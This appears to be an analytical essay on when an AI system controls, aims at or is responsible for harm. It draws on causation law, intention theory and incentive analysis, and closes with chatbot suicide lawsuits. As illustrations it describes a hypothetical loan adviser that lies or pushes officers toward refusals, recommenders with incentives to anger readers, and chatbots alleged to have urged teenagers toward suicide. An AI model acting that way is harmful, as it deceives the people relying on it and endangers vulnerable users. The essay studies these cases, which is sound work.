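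People seem to take robustness into account when they judge responsibility. Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, showed 102 participants animations of a player throwing a dart. A throw near the centre of the board earned three dice, a middling throw earned two, and a poor throw earned one. The player won if the dice added up to at least six, which happens in 1 of 6 possible rolls with one die, 26 of 36 with two, and 206 of 216 with three. Participants held the player more responsible for a win when more of the possible rolls would have won.

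A better throw also makes winning more probable, so this experiment can't separate robustness from probability. Grinfeld and colleagues explain the difference with two drugs for an illness from which 20 percent of untreated patients recover. Drug X cures 60 percent of patients whichever of two background conditions they have. Drug Y cures everyone with the first condition but doesn't help those with the second, so only 20 percent of them recover. If the two conditions are equally common, 60 percent of patients recover on either drug, but X is more robust. In later experiments that kept the probability of success equal, participants still assigned more responsibility for robust successes.

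The last experiment compared answers about how responsible the person was with answers about how strongly the action caused the result. Only the answers about responsibility rose with robustness, and Grinfeld and colleagues had expected the two to differ in this way. If a patient happens to have the first condition, drug Y raises the chance of recovery by 80 percentage points and X by only 40, but the doctor who prescribes Y has depended more on luck. These findings are persuasive about credit but less helpful for an AI that harms someone by accident, because the people in these experiments always intended the result.

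### Foreseeability and the eggshell skull

Negligence law generally holds defendants liable only for kinds of harm they could reasonably have foreseen, a limit that resembles a requirement of robustness. The leading case is the Privy Council's decision in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour and sailed away without trying to disperse it. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Their manager stopped the work, but let it continue after making enquiries and concluding that the oil was safe. About two days after the spill, molten metal apparently fell on floating cotton waste, which set the oil alight, and the wharf burned. The trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, and the Privy Council held that they were not liable for the fire.

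The verdict fits both ideas of control. The spill led to a fire only because of the cotton waste, the welding and a mistaken reassurance, so the connection between spill and fire was sensitive. No one on the departing ship steered events towards a fire.

Foreseeability and robustness do not always coincide, however. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in 1966 the Privy Council decided in their favour. On the evidence in that case, a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a real, though small, risk that the oil would catch fire. The fire was equally sensitive to circumstances in both lawsuits, but the findings about what the crew should have known differed. Robust consequences are usually easier to foresee, which is probably why foreseeability and robustness so often coincide.

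They give different answers under the eggshell-skull rule, which makes wrongdoers liable for the full harm to an unusually vulnerable victim. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn triggered cancer in tissue that was already prone to it, and he died three years later. Most people would have had a small scar. An English judge held the employer liable for the death because the burn was foreseeable, even if the cancer was not. He decided that *The Wagon Mound* had not changed the eggshell-skull rule.

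*R v Blaue* (1975) applied the same principle in criminal law. Robert Blaue stabbed an 18-year-old woman and pierced her lung. She was a Jehovah's Witness and died after refusing a blood transfusion that would have saved her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction, holding that violent people "must take their victims as they find them", including their religious beliefs.

This death was arguably robust, since a wound like hers would kill almost anyone who went without a transfusion. But it was sensitive compared with the outcomes of other patients in a modern hospital, most of whom would accept the blood. This is Shepherd's problem of selecting circumstances. The court resolved it by judging who should bear the risk that a victim would refuse treatment, and it did not let the attacker rely on her willingness to be treated.

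Blaue didn't steer towards his victim's death, whichever comparison is used. His conviction didn't depend on whether he would have done anything further if she had accepted the transfusion. The employer in *Leech Brain* didn't adjust its conduct to keep the cancer growing either. If a court applied the same rule to a company whose AI had wrongfully injured an unusually frail person, the company could owe damages for the whole injury, even though the AI would have done most people little harm and never steered towards the result.

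## Whether the system was aiming at the outcome

An AI adviser that rewrites its memos until a loan officer refuses a loan is steering towards refusals, but refusals may not be the reason it acts. If its designers reward it whenever an officer follows its advice, then once it has recommended refusal, it will push for one just as persistently as an adviser rewarded for refusals. Steering shows in how a system responds when conditions change, while aim concerns why it acts, so two systems can steer the same way and have different aims.

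### Incentives to control a variable

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility (the reward it tries to maximise), and the rest for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision shows something the agent knows when it chooses. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) combines these diagrams with causal models.

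In their example, a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the scores. Illness also keeps students away, so the lecturer would gain from controlling it, but the decision has no effect on who falls ill. An older definition asked only whether an agent would gain from setting a variable by magic. By that standard, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if nothing it does could bring that about. Carey and colleagues therefore required that the agent's decision be able to affect the variable. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the term "instrumental control incentive" for this narrower idea. The test has three steps:

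1. Find the agent's best policy and calculate its expected reward.
2. Keep the agent's decision as it is, but let one variable, X, respond as though the agent had chosen differently.
3. Recalculate the expected reward. If it has changed, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

The incentive exists if E[U] ≠ E[U with X = X(d)], where U is the reward and X(d) is the value X would have had after some other decision *d*. If several policies are equally good, the inequality must hold for each of them in at least one situation the agent might face. The incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* describes such variables as those an agent is both able and willing to control.

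Carey and colleagues apply the idea to an algorithm that selects posts on social media. In this version, which uses invented numbers, a news recommender shows a moderate reader either balanced stories, which leave her moderate, or angry stories, which make her angry. The table gives her expected clicks.

| Stories shown | If she is moderate | If she is angry |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 2 |
| Angry | 4 | 8 |

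If the recommender's reward is the number of real clicks, and balanced stories earn 5 clicks while angry ones earn 8, it shows angry stories. If it still showed angry stories but the user's opinions responded as though she had seen balanced ones, the reward would fall from 8 to 4. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender instead for the clicks that a model predicts from the reader's original opinions. Only the "moderate" column then counts. Balanced stories earn 5 and angry ones 4, so the recommender shows balanced stories. The reward would still be 5 if her opinions changed as though she had seen angry stories, so the recommender no longer has an incentive to change them.

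The harm can remain, however. Suppose that moderate readers click on angry stories 6 times, out of curiosity. The recommender then prefers angry stories even under the new reward, and the reader becomes angry as before. It has no instrumental control incentive on her opinions, because it earns 6 whatever she comes to think. But it does have an impact incentive, a broader term that covers any tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps to earn the reward or is a mere side effect. (Impact measures penalise both kinds of influence.)

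The new reward is also hard to build. The prediction must leave out the effect of changed opinions, and Carey and colleagues suggest learning it by showing each user only one post, or by assuming that posts don't affect one another. The first method gives very little information about each user, and the second assumes that the problem doesn't exist. They also warn that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions might still have one to change reading habits, and the same angry stories might change both.

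The loan adviser example shows that a system can keep its power over an outcome even when it has no incentive to control it. If the adviser receives a reward of 1 each time the officer refuses a loan, recommending refusal yields an average reward of 0.90. That average would fall to 0.05 if the officer responded as though the adviser had recommended approval, so the adviser has an incentive to control the officer's decision. If the reward instead comes from an auditor who checks each recommendation against the applicant's finances and ignores the officer's decision, the adviser no longer has that incentive, but a recommendation to refuse still leads to refusal nine times in ten.

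An instrumental control incentive is also not quite an aim. The test is whether the reward changes, in either direction. If angry stories earned 9 clicks from a moderate reader and 7 from an angry one, a recommender rewarded for real clicks would still show them, since balanced stories earn only 5. By this definition it would have an incentive on her opinions, even though her anger reduces its reward by two clicks. And the incentive is a property of the decision problem, so a badly trained system may never act on it.

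### Formal definitions of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, test whether an agent intended to affect a variable by supposing that the variable is already fixed at the value the agent's action would give it. If some alternative action would then be at least as good for the agent, affecting the variable was its reason for acting. The test is based on the idea that people who act in order to affect something would have no reason to act if that thing were already settled.

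People often have more than one reason for an action. Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he wants both of them dead. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. To avoid this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of variables that, when fixed together, removes the reason to act.

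The definition also needs a baseline. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if everyone expected him to take a different job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents, that job is the baseline, and he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also hold that an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best one the action could produce. This condition separates the outcome an agent wants from others it only risks. For example, a surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

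*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which this condition gives the wrong answer. A video recommender earns reward when people watch. It can show comedy, drama or addictive material, and viewers watch if the material is addictive or suits their taste. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest reward. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep. But because a sleeping viewer is the best possible outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intended the viewing by people who fell asleep and did not intend the viewing by people who watched because the material was addictive.

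Ward and colleagues ask instead what would happen if another action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If that would make the other action just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. They apply this test only to the circumstances in which the action made a difference, which excludes the sleeping viewer, who would have "watched" anyway. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would not start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. Lawyers have a wider category, indirect intent, which also covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain. It would include the destruction of the car, and perhaps the reader's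 anger if the recommender could predict it.

Ward and colleagues prove that, under the revised definition, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world. So an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't affect. They also prove that intention requires a path in the diagram from the decision through the outcome to the reward, the same path that an instrumental control incentive requires.

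### Inferring aim from behaviour

An AI system's beliefs and goals are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test, which guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. This complements the test for steering, which makes the outcome harder to reach and checks whether the system compensates. For example, the bank could tell the adviser that its software will reject an application whatever the officer does. An adviser that aims at refusals then no longer has a reason to persuade her, but one that aims at her agreement still does.

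Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. With a coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route. Both agents reach the coin on ordinary levels, so the difference between them appears only with the intervention.

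The test is less reliable with language models, because the sentence that fixes the outcome can also have other effects. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. More probably, the added sentence drew GPT-4's attention to the text's subject.

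The behavioural version also assumes that a system stops doing something once it gains nothing from it. An adviser that kept writing memos out of habit would wrongly appear to have some other aim. A thermostat passes the test because it stops heating a room that is sure to stay at 20 degrees. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

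### Knowledge and control over one's own actions

Someone can be responsible for an outcome without aiming at it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, requires that the agent's action caused the outcome and that the agent believed another action would have made the outcome less likely. If the agent believed no action would have, it is enough that it believed another action was equally likely to lead to the outcome but less likely to be a cause of it.

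The order of these two comparisons matters. In one of Beckers's examples, an assassin thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. He can flip a second switch that makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, he has a 40 percent chance of being a cause of the explosion if he flips the switch and a 60 percent chance if he leaves it alone. An earlier definition by Braham and van Hees depends only on whether he minimised his chance of being a cause, so it implies that he is not responsible for the explosion if he flips the switch. Beckers's definition implies that he is responsible, which is more convincing because he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 60 to 100 percent. The second comparison applies to a firing squad in which each marksman is sure that the others will shoot. None of them can make the death less likely, but each could avoid causing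 it.

A loan adviser that predicts officers' responses correctly would meet Beckers's conditions whenever its recommendation caused a refusal, even if its reward came from the auditor. Beckers also lists a control condition but assumes that AI systems meet it, since an action counts as under the AI's control if it results from the program running correctly. This is control over the action, such as a weather app has over its forecast, rather than control over the outcome.

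List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a higher standard for control over one's own actions, requiring that the agent's beliefs, goals or intentions make the difference to what it does. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. She would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and she would still have raised it if she had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of her neurons is too detailed to explain the vote in this way, because many other states would have carried the same intention.

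List argues that an AI system has this kind of control if its representations and goals sometimes explain its actions better than a description of the underlying algorithm does. He thinks this is a realistic possibility but doesn't try to settle which current systems qualify. For the loan adviser, a tester could change its estimate of the applicant's debts and see whether the recommendation changes, then hold the estimate fixed and change only the file's layout. The adviser would fail the test if a new font alone changed its recommendation from "refuse" to "approve".

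Passing would show that the recommendation was the adviser's own doing in List's sense, but not that the adviser controlled the loan, because an officer might ignore every recommendation. Controlling an outcome also doesn't seem to require List's kind of control, since a thermostat keeps a room warm without having beliefs.

### Intended consequences in criminal law

Criminal courts sometimes let aim make up for a lack of control. Lawyers have a saying that "intended consequences are never too remote". In *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse a bottle of poison, said it was medicine and told her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but another child in the household did. The mother was convicted of murder, although she didn't control how the poison reached the baby and hadn't planned for it to happen that way.

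*Novus Actus and Beyond* explains why courts drop the usual requirement of foreseeability in such cases. The requirement protects people who had no reason to expect harm and so no reason to hold back, but someone who intends a death already has a reason not to act. The article says this reasoning applies even if the defendant had "unusually little control" over how events unfolded. It limits the argument to outcomes that are criminal to bring about, so the argument would not cover an adviser that aimed at lawful refusals.

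Lawyers disagree about how unusual the route from an act to the intended death can be for the act to still count as murder. Glanville Williams wrote that a poisoner would not be guilty of murder if the victim choked on the pill before the poison could work. A reviewer replied with a case in which a court held that it was murder when a man kicked his victim, intending to kill, and the victim choked to death on brandy given by a doctor.

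A nephew who wants to inherit suggests that his uncle take a cruise, hoping that the ship will sink, and it does. The suggestion was a but-for cause of the death. The nephew also intended the death by Ward and colleagues' definition, because he would not have made the suggestion if his uncle had been certain to die without it. But he did not control the death. He could keep his uncle off the ship, but he could not make it sink, and once it had sailed he could do nothing to make the death more likely.

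*Novus Actus and Beyond* denies that this is a counterexample to the saying, arguing that nobody could realistically see the suggestion as part of a project to kill the uncle. This seems right, but surely the reason is how little the nephew could do. If he had known that the ship had a one in ten chance of sinking, sending his uncle aboard would look much more like attempted murder, although his hope would be the same. So even where the law relies on aim, it seems to require some power over the outcome, but far less than control.

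Conversely, people can be liable for negligence even when they never wanted the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness leaves out intention. It starts with how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, and reduces that amount if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. For a loan adviser that could just as easily have recommended approving a creditworthy applicant, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, whatever its reward was. Ignorance doesn't always excuse an agent either. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without reading the warnings may honestly believe it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability of death he should have known.

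Sometimes the negligence is the failure to keep control. In *R v Dalloway*, a man was driving a horse and cart without holding the reins when a child ran out in front of it and was killed. The court held that he was to blame only if his failure to hold the reins had caused the death, meaning that he could have stopped in time if he had been holding them.

It is better to treat aim as a separate reason for blame than as part of control. If a loan officer accepts whatever an AI adviser recommends, the adviser controls the loan even if it is rewarded only for accuracy. Rewarding it for refusals would not increase that control. But aim is good evidence of what a system will do next. If the bank tells officers to ignore the adviser, an adviser that aims at refusals has a reason to look for another way to cause them, but one that causes them only as a side effect does not.

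## When a person's choice stands between the AI and the harm

An AI adviser recommends whether to refuse a loan, and then an officer decides. Criminal courts have long dealt with similar cases, because people often do harm by supplying, persuading or provoking someone else. Judges have to decide when the other person's choice relieves the first person of responsibility. If an officer's choice would relieve the adviser in the same way, that is a good reason to say that the adviser only influenced the refusal.

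### Causing, giving reasons and giving opportunities

The most influential rule comes from Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. They begin with cases in which we say "He pushed it" or "He broke it". In a passage quoted in Steward's *Causing Things and Doing Things* (2014), they treat causing harm as a longer-range version of these cases. Someone who drops a lit match in dry leaves causes the forest fire, because the fire then needs only normal conditions, such as a breeze. If the harm also needs another person to act, it no longer resembles the cases they began with.

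Hart and Honoré distinguish between giving someone a reason to act and giving them an opportunity. Leaving a house unlocked gives a thief an opportunity, while paying the thief to break in gives a reason. Williams (1989), in *Finis for Novus Actus?*, quotes their view that, among reasons, only "threats, lies or authority" can reasonably be said to cause another person to commit a crime. Someone who takes a bribe or follows disinterested advice acts "in consequence of" the other's conduct, a weaker connection. Williams thought it clearer to say that a bribe and a threat may both be factual causes, but that the law attributes the crime only to the person who made the threat. His wording is better, because a bribe can make just as much difference as a threat.

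These categories apply to the loan example as follows.

| What happens | Relation to the refusal |
|---|---|
| The AI gives an honest recommendation | It gives the officer a reason, by advice |
| The AI invents a debt | It causes her to refuse, by a lie |
| The bank orders officers to obey the AI | The bank causes her to refuse, by authority |
| Software sends the file to a careless officer | It gives her an opportunity to make a mistake |

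Gardner's *Causation in the Law* suggests that wrongdoers bear more of the risk of what they give others a reason to do than of what they only make possible. A stabbing gives a doctor a reason to operate, so the attacker usually remains responsible if the operation goes badly. A burglary gives the investigating officer only an opportunity to steal the victim's wallet, so the burglar is unlikely to be responsible for that theft.

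Hart and Honoré's rule is that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person, who is not working together with the first, normally ends the first person's responsibility for what follows. Williams described such a person as old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and not under pressure or stress that the first person created. He conceded that this was not a scientific theory, since people's choices obviously have causes. (Whether the rule reflects common sense, as Hart and Honoré believed, is a separate dispute.)

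Despite the rule, someone who supplies a murder weapon can be guilty as an accessory to the killer's crime. But an accessory must have helped someone else commit a crime, and a person who takes a fatal dose of a drug usually commits no homicide, so the supplier can't be an accessory to one. Legislators have partly filled this gap with separate offences. In Williams's example, a man who supplies a pill to someone who knowingly uses it for suicide is guilty of assisting suicide but not of murder, even if he wanted the person dead.

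### People used as instruments

The rule does not apply when the second person is an innocent agent, someone the first person uses as an instrument. *Causation in the Law* illustrates this with young offenders on a government outing to the seaside who vandalise some yachts. In a civil case, the government department could be responsible, since the offenders' behaviour was fairly predictable. A criminal court would treat the department as directly responsible only if the department had made them its innocent agents, for example by drugging or hypnotising them, or by deceiving them into thinking they were supposed to damage the yachts. The department would then be in the same position as someone who kills with a spring-gun.

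In *R v Michael*, a child unknowingly gave a baby poison that the baby's mother had supplied. Williams considered a variation in which the child who gave the poison was 14 and also wanted the baby dead. On his understanding of the rule, the mother would not be guilty of murder as the perpetrator. He admitted that this might seem absurd, but pointed out that a court could convict her of attempted murder and punish her just as severely. So a ruling that someone did not cause a death doesn't mean that the person did nothing wrong.

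A loan officer becomes an innocent agent if the AI gives her a false credit history and she refuses the loan because of it. She uses her own judgment, perhaps very carefully, but the false history determines the result. Careful review doesn't prevent this if the AI is the reviewer's only source of facts.

### The syringe and the shotgun

In *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, a man told Simon Kennedy that he wanted something to help him sleep. *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) recounts that Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to the man, who injected himself, returned the empty syringe and soon afterwards stopped breathing. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in 2007. Lord Bingham reasoned that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions about how to act. The man had chosen to take the drug Kennedy supplied. The judges held that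 a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely and voluntarily takes the drug and dies.

The Court of Appeal had reached a different result in *R v Pagett* (1983), where the second person acted under pressure. David Pagett held a 16-year-old girl in front of him as a shield and fired a shotgun at police officers in the dark. They fired back and killed her. The judges upheld his manslaughter conviction because a reasonable act of self-defence against the defendant's own attack does not relieve him of responsibility. Kennedy's customer was under no such pressure and could have put the syringe down.

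Antje du Bois-Pedain argues in *Novus Actus and Beyond* that the words "free, deliberate and informed" don't explain this difference. If an officer's shot at a man behind a human shield can be voluntary enough to make the police liable in a civil case for negligently killing the hostage, it is hard to see how the same shot can be unfree in the criminal case. She also finds it strange to treat someone addicted to heroin as a model of free choice, when philosophers use addiction as a standard example of unfree choice.

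Her objection to the wording is convincing, but the two verdicts are still consistent with a narrower idea of freedom. The officers' act can count as unfree when judging Pagett, because he created the danger they were responding to, and still be free enough for others to criticise how they responded. Addiction is harder to fit into this account, because Kennedy didn't create his customer's craving but did supply the drug that would satisfy it.

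### A request to die

Berlinah Wallace threw acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen, in 2015. He spent months in a coma and woke with constant pain, extreme disfigurement and worsening disabilities. He later moved to a hospital in Belgium (his home country, according to *Novus Actus and Beyond*) and asked for euthanasia. Doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind, that his request was voluntary and lasting, and that nothing could relieve his suffering. They then ended his life, as Belgian law allowed.

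The judge at Wallace's murder trial ruled that she had no case to answer, because van Dongen's request to die and the doctors' decision to grant it both seemed to be free, deliberate and informed choices. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2018. It treated the death as a suicide, since the doctors would not have acted without his request, and told the trial judge to ask whether suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury acquitted Wallace of murder and convicted her of a lesser offence, for which she received a life sentence with a minimum term of 12 years.

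The criminal law scholars Andrew Simester and Bob Sullivan criticised the appeal ruling, emphasising that the doctor had no obligation to give the injection and did so after calm consideration. Du Bois-Pedain replies with the case of a woman who becomes pregnant after a rape and has an abortion. The doctor could have refused on grounds of conscience, but Du Bois-Pedain argues that the rapist is surely still responsible for the woman's need for an abortion. This reply is strong where the doctors are concerned, because they were providing a lawful medical service for an injury that someone else had inflicted. It is less decisive about van Dongen's own choice, because a doctor's willingness to help doesn't settle how free a patient's decision was.

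### The whisky and the weak swimmer

In 2019 a jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher who had changed his will in Field's favour, but the conviction no longer stands. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the UK Supreme Court recorded that Field had repeatedly drugged Farquhar in secret during 2015, encouraged him to drink, and tried to convince him he was developing dementia. Farquhar had thought they were in a loving relationship.

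Farquhar probably died from a combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative, which was in his body at a level consistent with a normal dose. Field said he had left the whisky as a temptation and gone. The prosecution alleged that he had stayed, given Farquhar the drink and possibly smothered him. The trial judge told the jurors they could find that Field had caused the death by giving Farquhar the whisky, even if Farquhar had agreed to drink it, unless Farquhar had known that Field meant it to kill him.

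The Court of Appeal approved this direction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer. A false friend persuades the swimmer to go into the sea by promising to rescue him, but secretly intends to let him drown. If the swimmer has a one in ten chance of getting into difficulty, and a real rescuer would save him nine times in ten, he thinks he is taking a 1 percent risk of drowning when the risk is actually 10 percent. The judges reasoned that Farquhar was similarly mistaken about his danger, because he believed he was drinking with someone who would take care of him.

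Du Bois-Pedain finds the comparison weak because people don't normally choose drinking companions to provide emergency help. Farquhar knew what whisky was and how strong it was. If he had known Field wanted him dead, he would probably have refused to drink with him, but that doesn't show he misunderstood the drink. The comparison would be stronger if there were evidence that Farquhar drank more than usual because he was relying on Field to watch over him.

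The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent Field's case back to the courts. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal (2026) quashed the conviction. The judges held that Field's secret intention had not changed the act of drinking, and that his conduct with the whisky was not materially different from Kennedy's with the heroin. They also criticised the trial judge for effectively preventing the jury from deciding whether Farquhar had drunk voluntarily. The jury directions had joined whisky, sedative and smothering with "and/or", so the jurors could have convicted Field without clearly finding that he had smothered Farquhar.

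Prosecutors appealed, and one issue before the UK Supreme Court in *R v Field* (2026) was whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. In December 2026 the justices unanimously dismissed the appeal and kept the *Kennedy* rule. A supplier's secret intent to kill does not by itself make a person's decision to drink or take a drug uninformed. Field now faces a retrial (Hits Radio, *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*).

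This ruling limits the saying that intended consequences are never too remote. A defendant who intends to kill may be held to have caused the death even if it happens in an unexpected way, but that intention doesn't by itself turn the victim's informed choice into the defendant's act.

The ruling applies less neatly to advice. Whisky has the same effect whoever pours it, but the value of advice depends on the adviser's motives. If an AI earns a reward for every refusal and hides this from the officer, she will trust its recommendations more than she should. Her position is then closer to the swimmer's than to Farquhar's, because the hidden aim affects the quality of the advice she relies on. But if the AI gives her a complete and accurate file and she draws her own conclusion from it, the AI's aim does not affect how well informed she is.

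### Words that overcome hesitation

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the defendant used only words. Michelle Carter was 17 when she encouraged her 18-year-old boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. In July 2014 he began an attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. Carter, who was miles away and talking to him on the phone, told him to get back in. He got back in and died.

A Massachusetts judge, sitting without a jury, convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017. Roy had planned his own death for some time, but the judge found that he interrupted the attempt when he left the truck, and that Carter's instruction to return caused his death. The judge didn't base his finding of causation on her earlier text messages. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the conviction in 2019, accepting that she had pressured Roy until his will gave way, and the U.S. Supreme Court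 declined to hear her case.

It is doubtful that this satisfies Hart and Honoré's rule. Carter had not threatened or deceived Roy, and he could have ended the call. An English prosecutor would more naturally have charged her with encouraging suicide, but Massachusetts had no such offence. The best argument for the verdict is that Roy had decided to stop and Carter reversed that decision. This made a clear difference, whereas urging him to carry on with a settled plan might have added little.

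The evidence for that difference was thin because nobody recorded the call. The prosecution relied on a message Carter sent to a friend about two months later, saying she had told Roy to get back in. A court examining a chatbot's part in a death would often have the whole conversation, so it could look for a similar moment of hesitation and see how the system responded.

### Feinberg's alternative

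The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that an act can belong both to the person who performs it and to the person who prompted it. He compared prompting someone to pulling a trigger. If the slightest pressure is enough to make a person act, that person's own character explains most of the act. If it takes enormous pressure to make a person do something he would otherwise have resisted, the act belongs partly to whoever applied the pressure, even if the person who gave in acted voluntarily. Feinberg also held that the more predictable a response is, the less likely it is to relieve the person who prompted it of responsibility.

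He didn't define "expectable". *Novus Actus and Beyond* infers from his examples that it covers responses that ordinary experience would lead us to expect, and unusual ones that the first person expected because of special knowledge. Du Bois-Pedain adds that people who knowingly exploit someone's weakness can't excuse themselves by pointing out how little pressure it took.

She considers *Wallace* an especially clear case on this account. Van Dongen had wanted to live and was willing to endure painful treatment as long as he had some hope of improvement. He asked to die only after doctors had ruled out improvement. His injuries therefore gave him an extremely strong push towards that decision, and Wallace had inflicted them to ruin his life. The jury acquitted Wallace of murder, but this is not strong evidence against this view, because the jurors had to answer a different question. They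 could have believed that the injuries were the overwhelming reason for his decision and still doubted that anyone would have foreseen it on the night of the attack.

Du Bois-Pedain argues that in *Field*, Farquhar's drinking was due less to his own tastes than to a long campaign to undermine his confidence in his mind and give him reasons to seek escape in alcohol. This is a more plausible basis for holding Field responsible than his secret intention, but the extent to which the campaign caused the drinking is disputable. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) records that Farquhar was not an alcoholic, that he liked malt whisky, and that by his own account he drank too much of it. A jury applying Feinberg's account would have to decide how much of the drinking that night was due to the campaign. Five years after du Bois-Pedain wrote, the Supreme Court kept *Kennedy*, which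 makes it harder for an English court to adopt her approach where a competent adult knowingly drinks or takes a drug.

Another difficulty with Feinberg's account is that the strength of the push and the expectability of the response can support opposite conclusions. A man who asks for heroin and receives a full syringe is very likely to use it, but Kennedy hardly had to push him at all. The expectable response is a reason to hold Kennedy responsible for the death, while the light push is a reason not to. Du Bois-Pedain's point about exploitation helps only if Kennedy was knowingly taking advantage of an addiction. A judge would still have to decide how much weight to give each consideration, and Feinberg offers no formula for doing so.

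Hart and Honoré's rule is more predictable because it treats choices as either free or not, but the cases fit better with Feinberg's view that freedom comes in degrees. Roy was under less pressure than the officers facing Pagett's shotgun, but more than Kennedy's customer.

### Chatbots and suicide

The same question arises when families sue AI companies over suicides. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ends a negligent defendant's liability. They make exceptions if the defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse, or if the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. Under the second exception, the suicide is the harm the defendant was supposed to guard against, so it would make little sense for the suicide to excuse the failure.

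In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleges that the company designed its product to create emotional dependence, that Sewell withdrew from his family as he became attached to a chatbot, and that shortly before he died it urged him to "come home" to it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the case produced no finding on what caused his death.

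*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer, arguing that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. No court had made findings on either side's claims at that point.

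OpenAI's arguments concern different stages of the inquiry. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether he would have died at the same time without ChatGPT, in which case it was not a but-for cause. His alleged misuse bears on whether his own conduct should relieve the company of legal responsibility. The referrals to sources of help are evidence about which way the system pushed him, but their number alone can't settle the matter, because one message that talked him out of telling his mother could matter more than a hundred referrals.

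On Hart and Honoré's account, the users' ages are a serious obstacle for the companies. Lord Bingham's "never" applied only to fully informed and responsible adults, and these users were 14 and 16. The account protects companies more if the user was a competent adult who had accurate information and knew he was talking to software. What the chatbot said also matters under this account. A chatbot that describes a method gives the user an opportunity, one that argues for suicide gives him a reason, and one that falsely tells him his family would be better off without him comes closer to causing his act by a lie.

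Feinberg's account depends less on the user's age than on what information the system had about him. A teenager who was already suicidal may have needed little prompting, which would favour the company. But if he had repeatedly told the chatbot about his state of mind, a dangerous response from him was more to be expected. Du Bois-Pedain's point about exploitation is harder to apply, because exploitation requires someone to knowingly take advantage of the user's weakness. A company that trained its chatbot to keep people talking may not have known about any particular user's condition, even though the information was on its servers.

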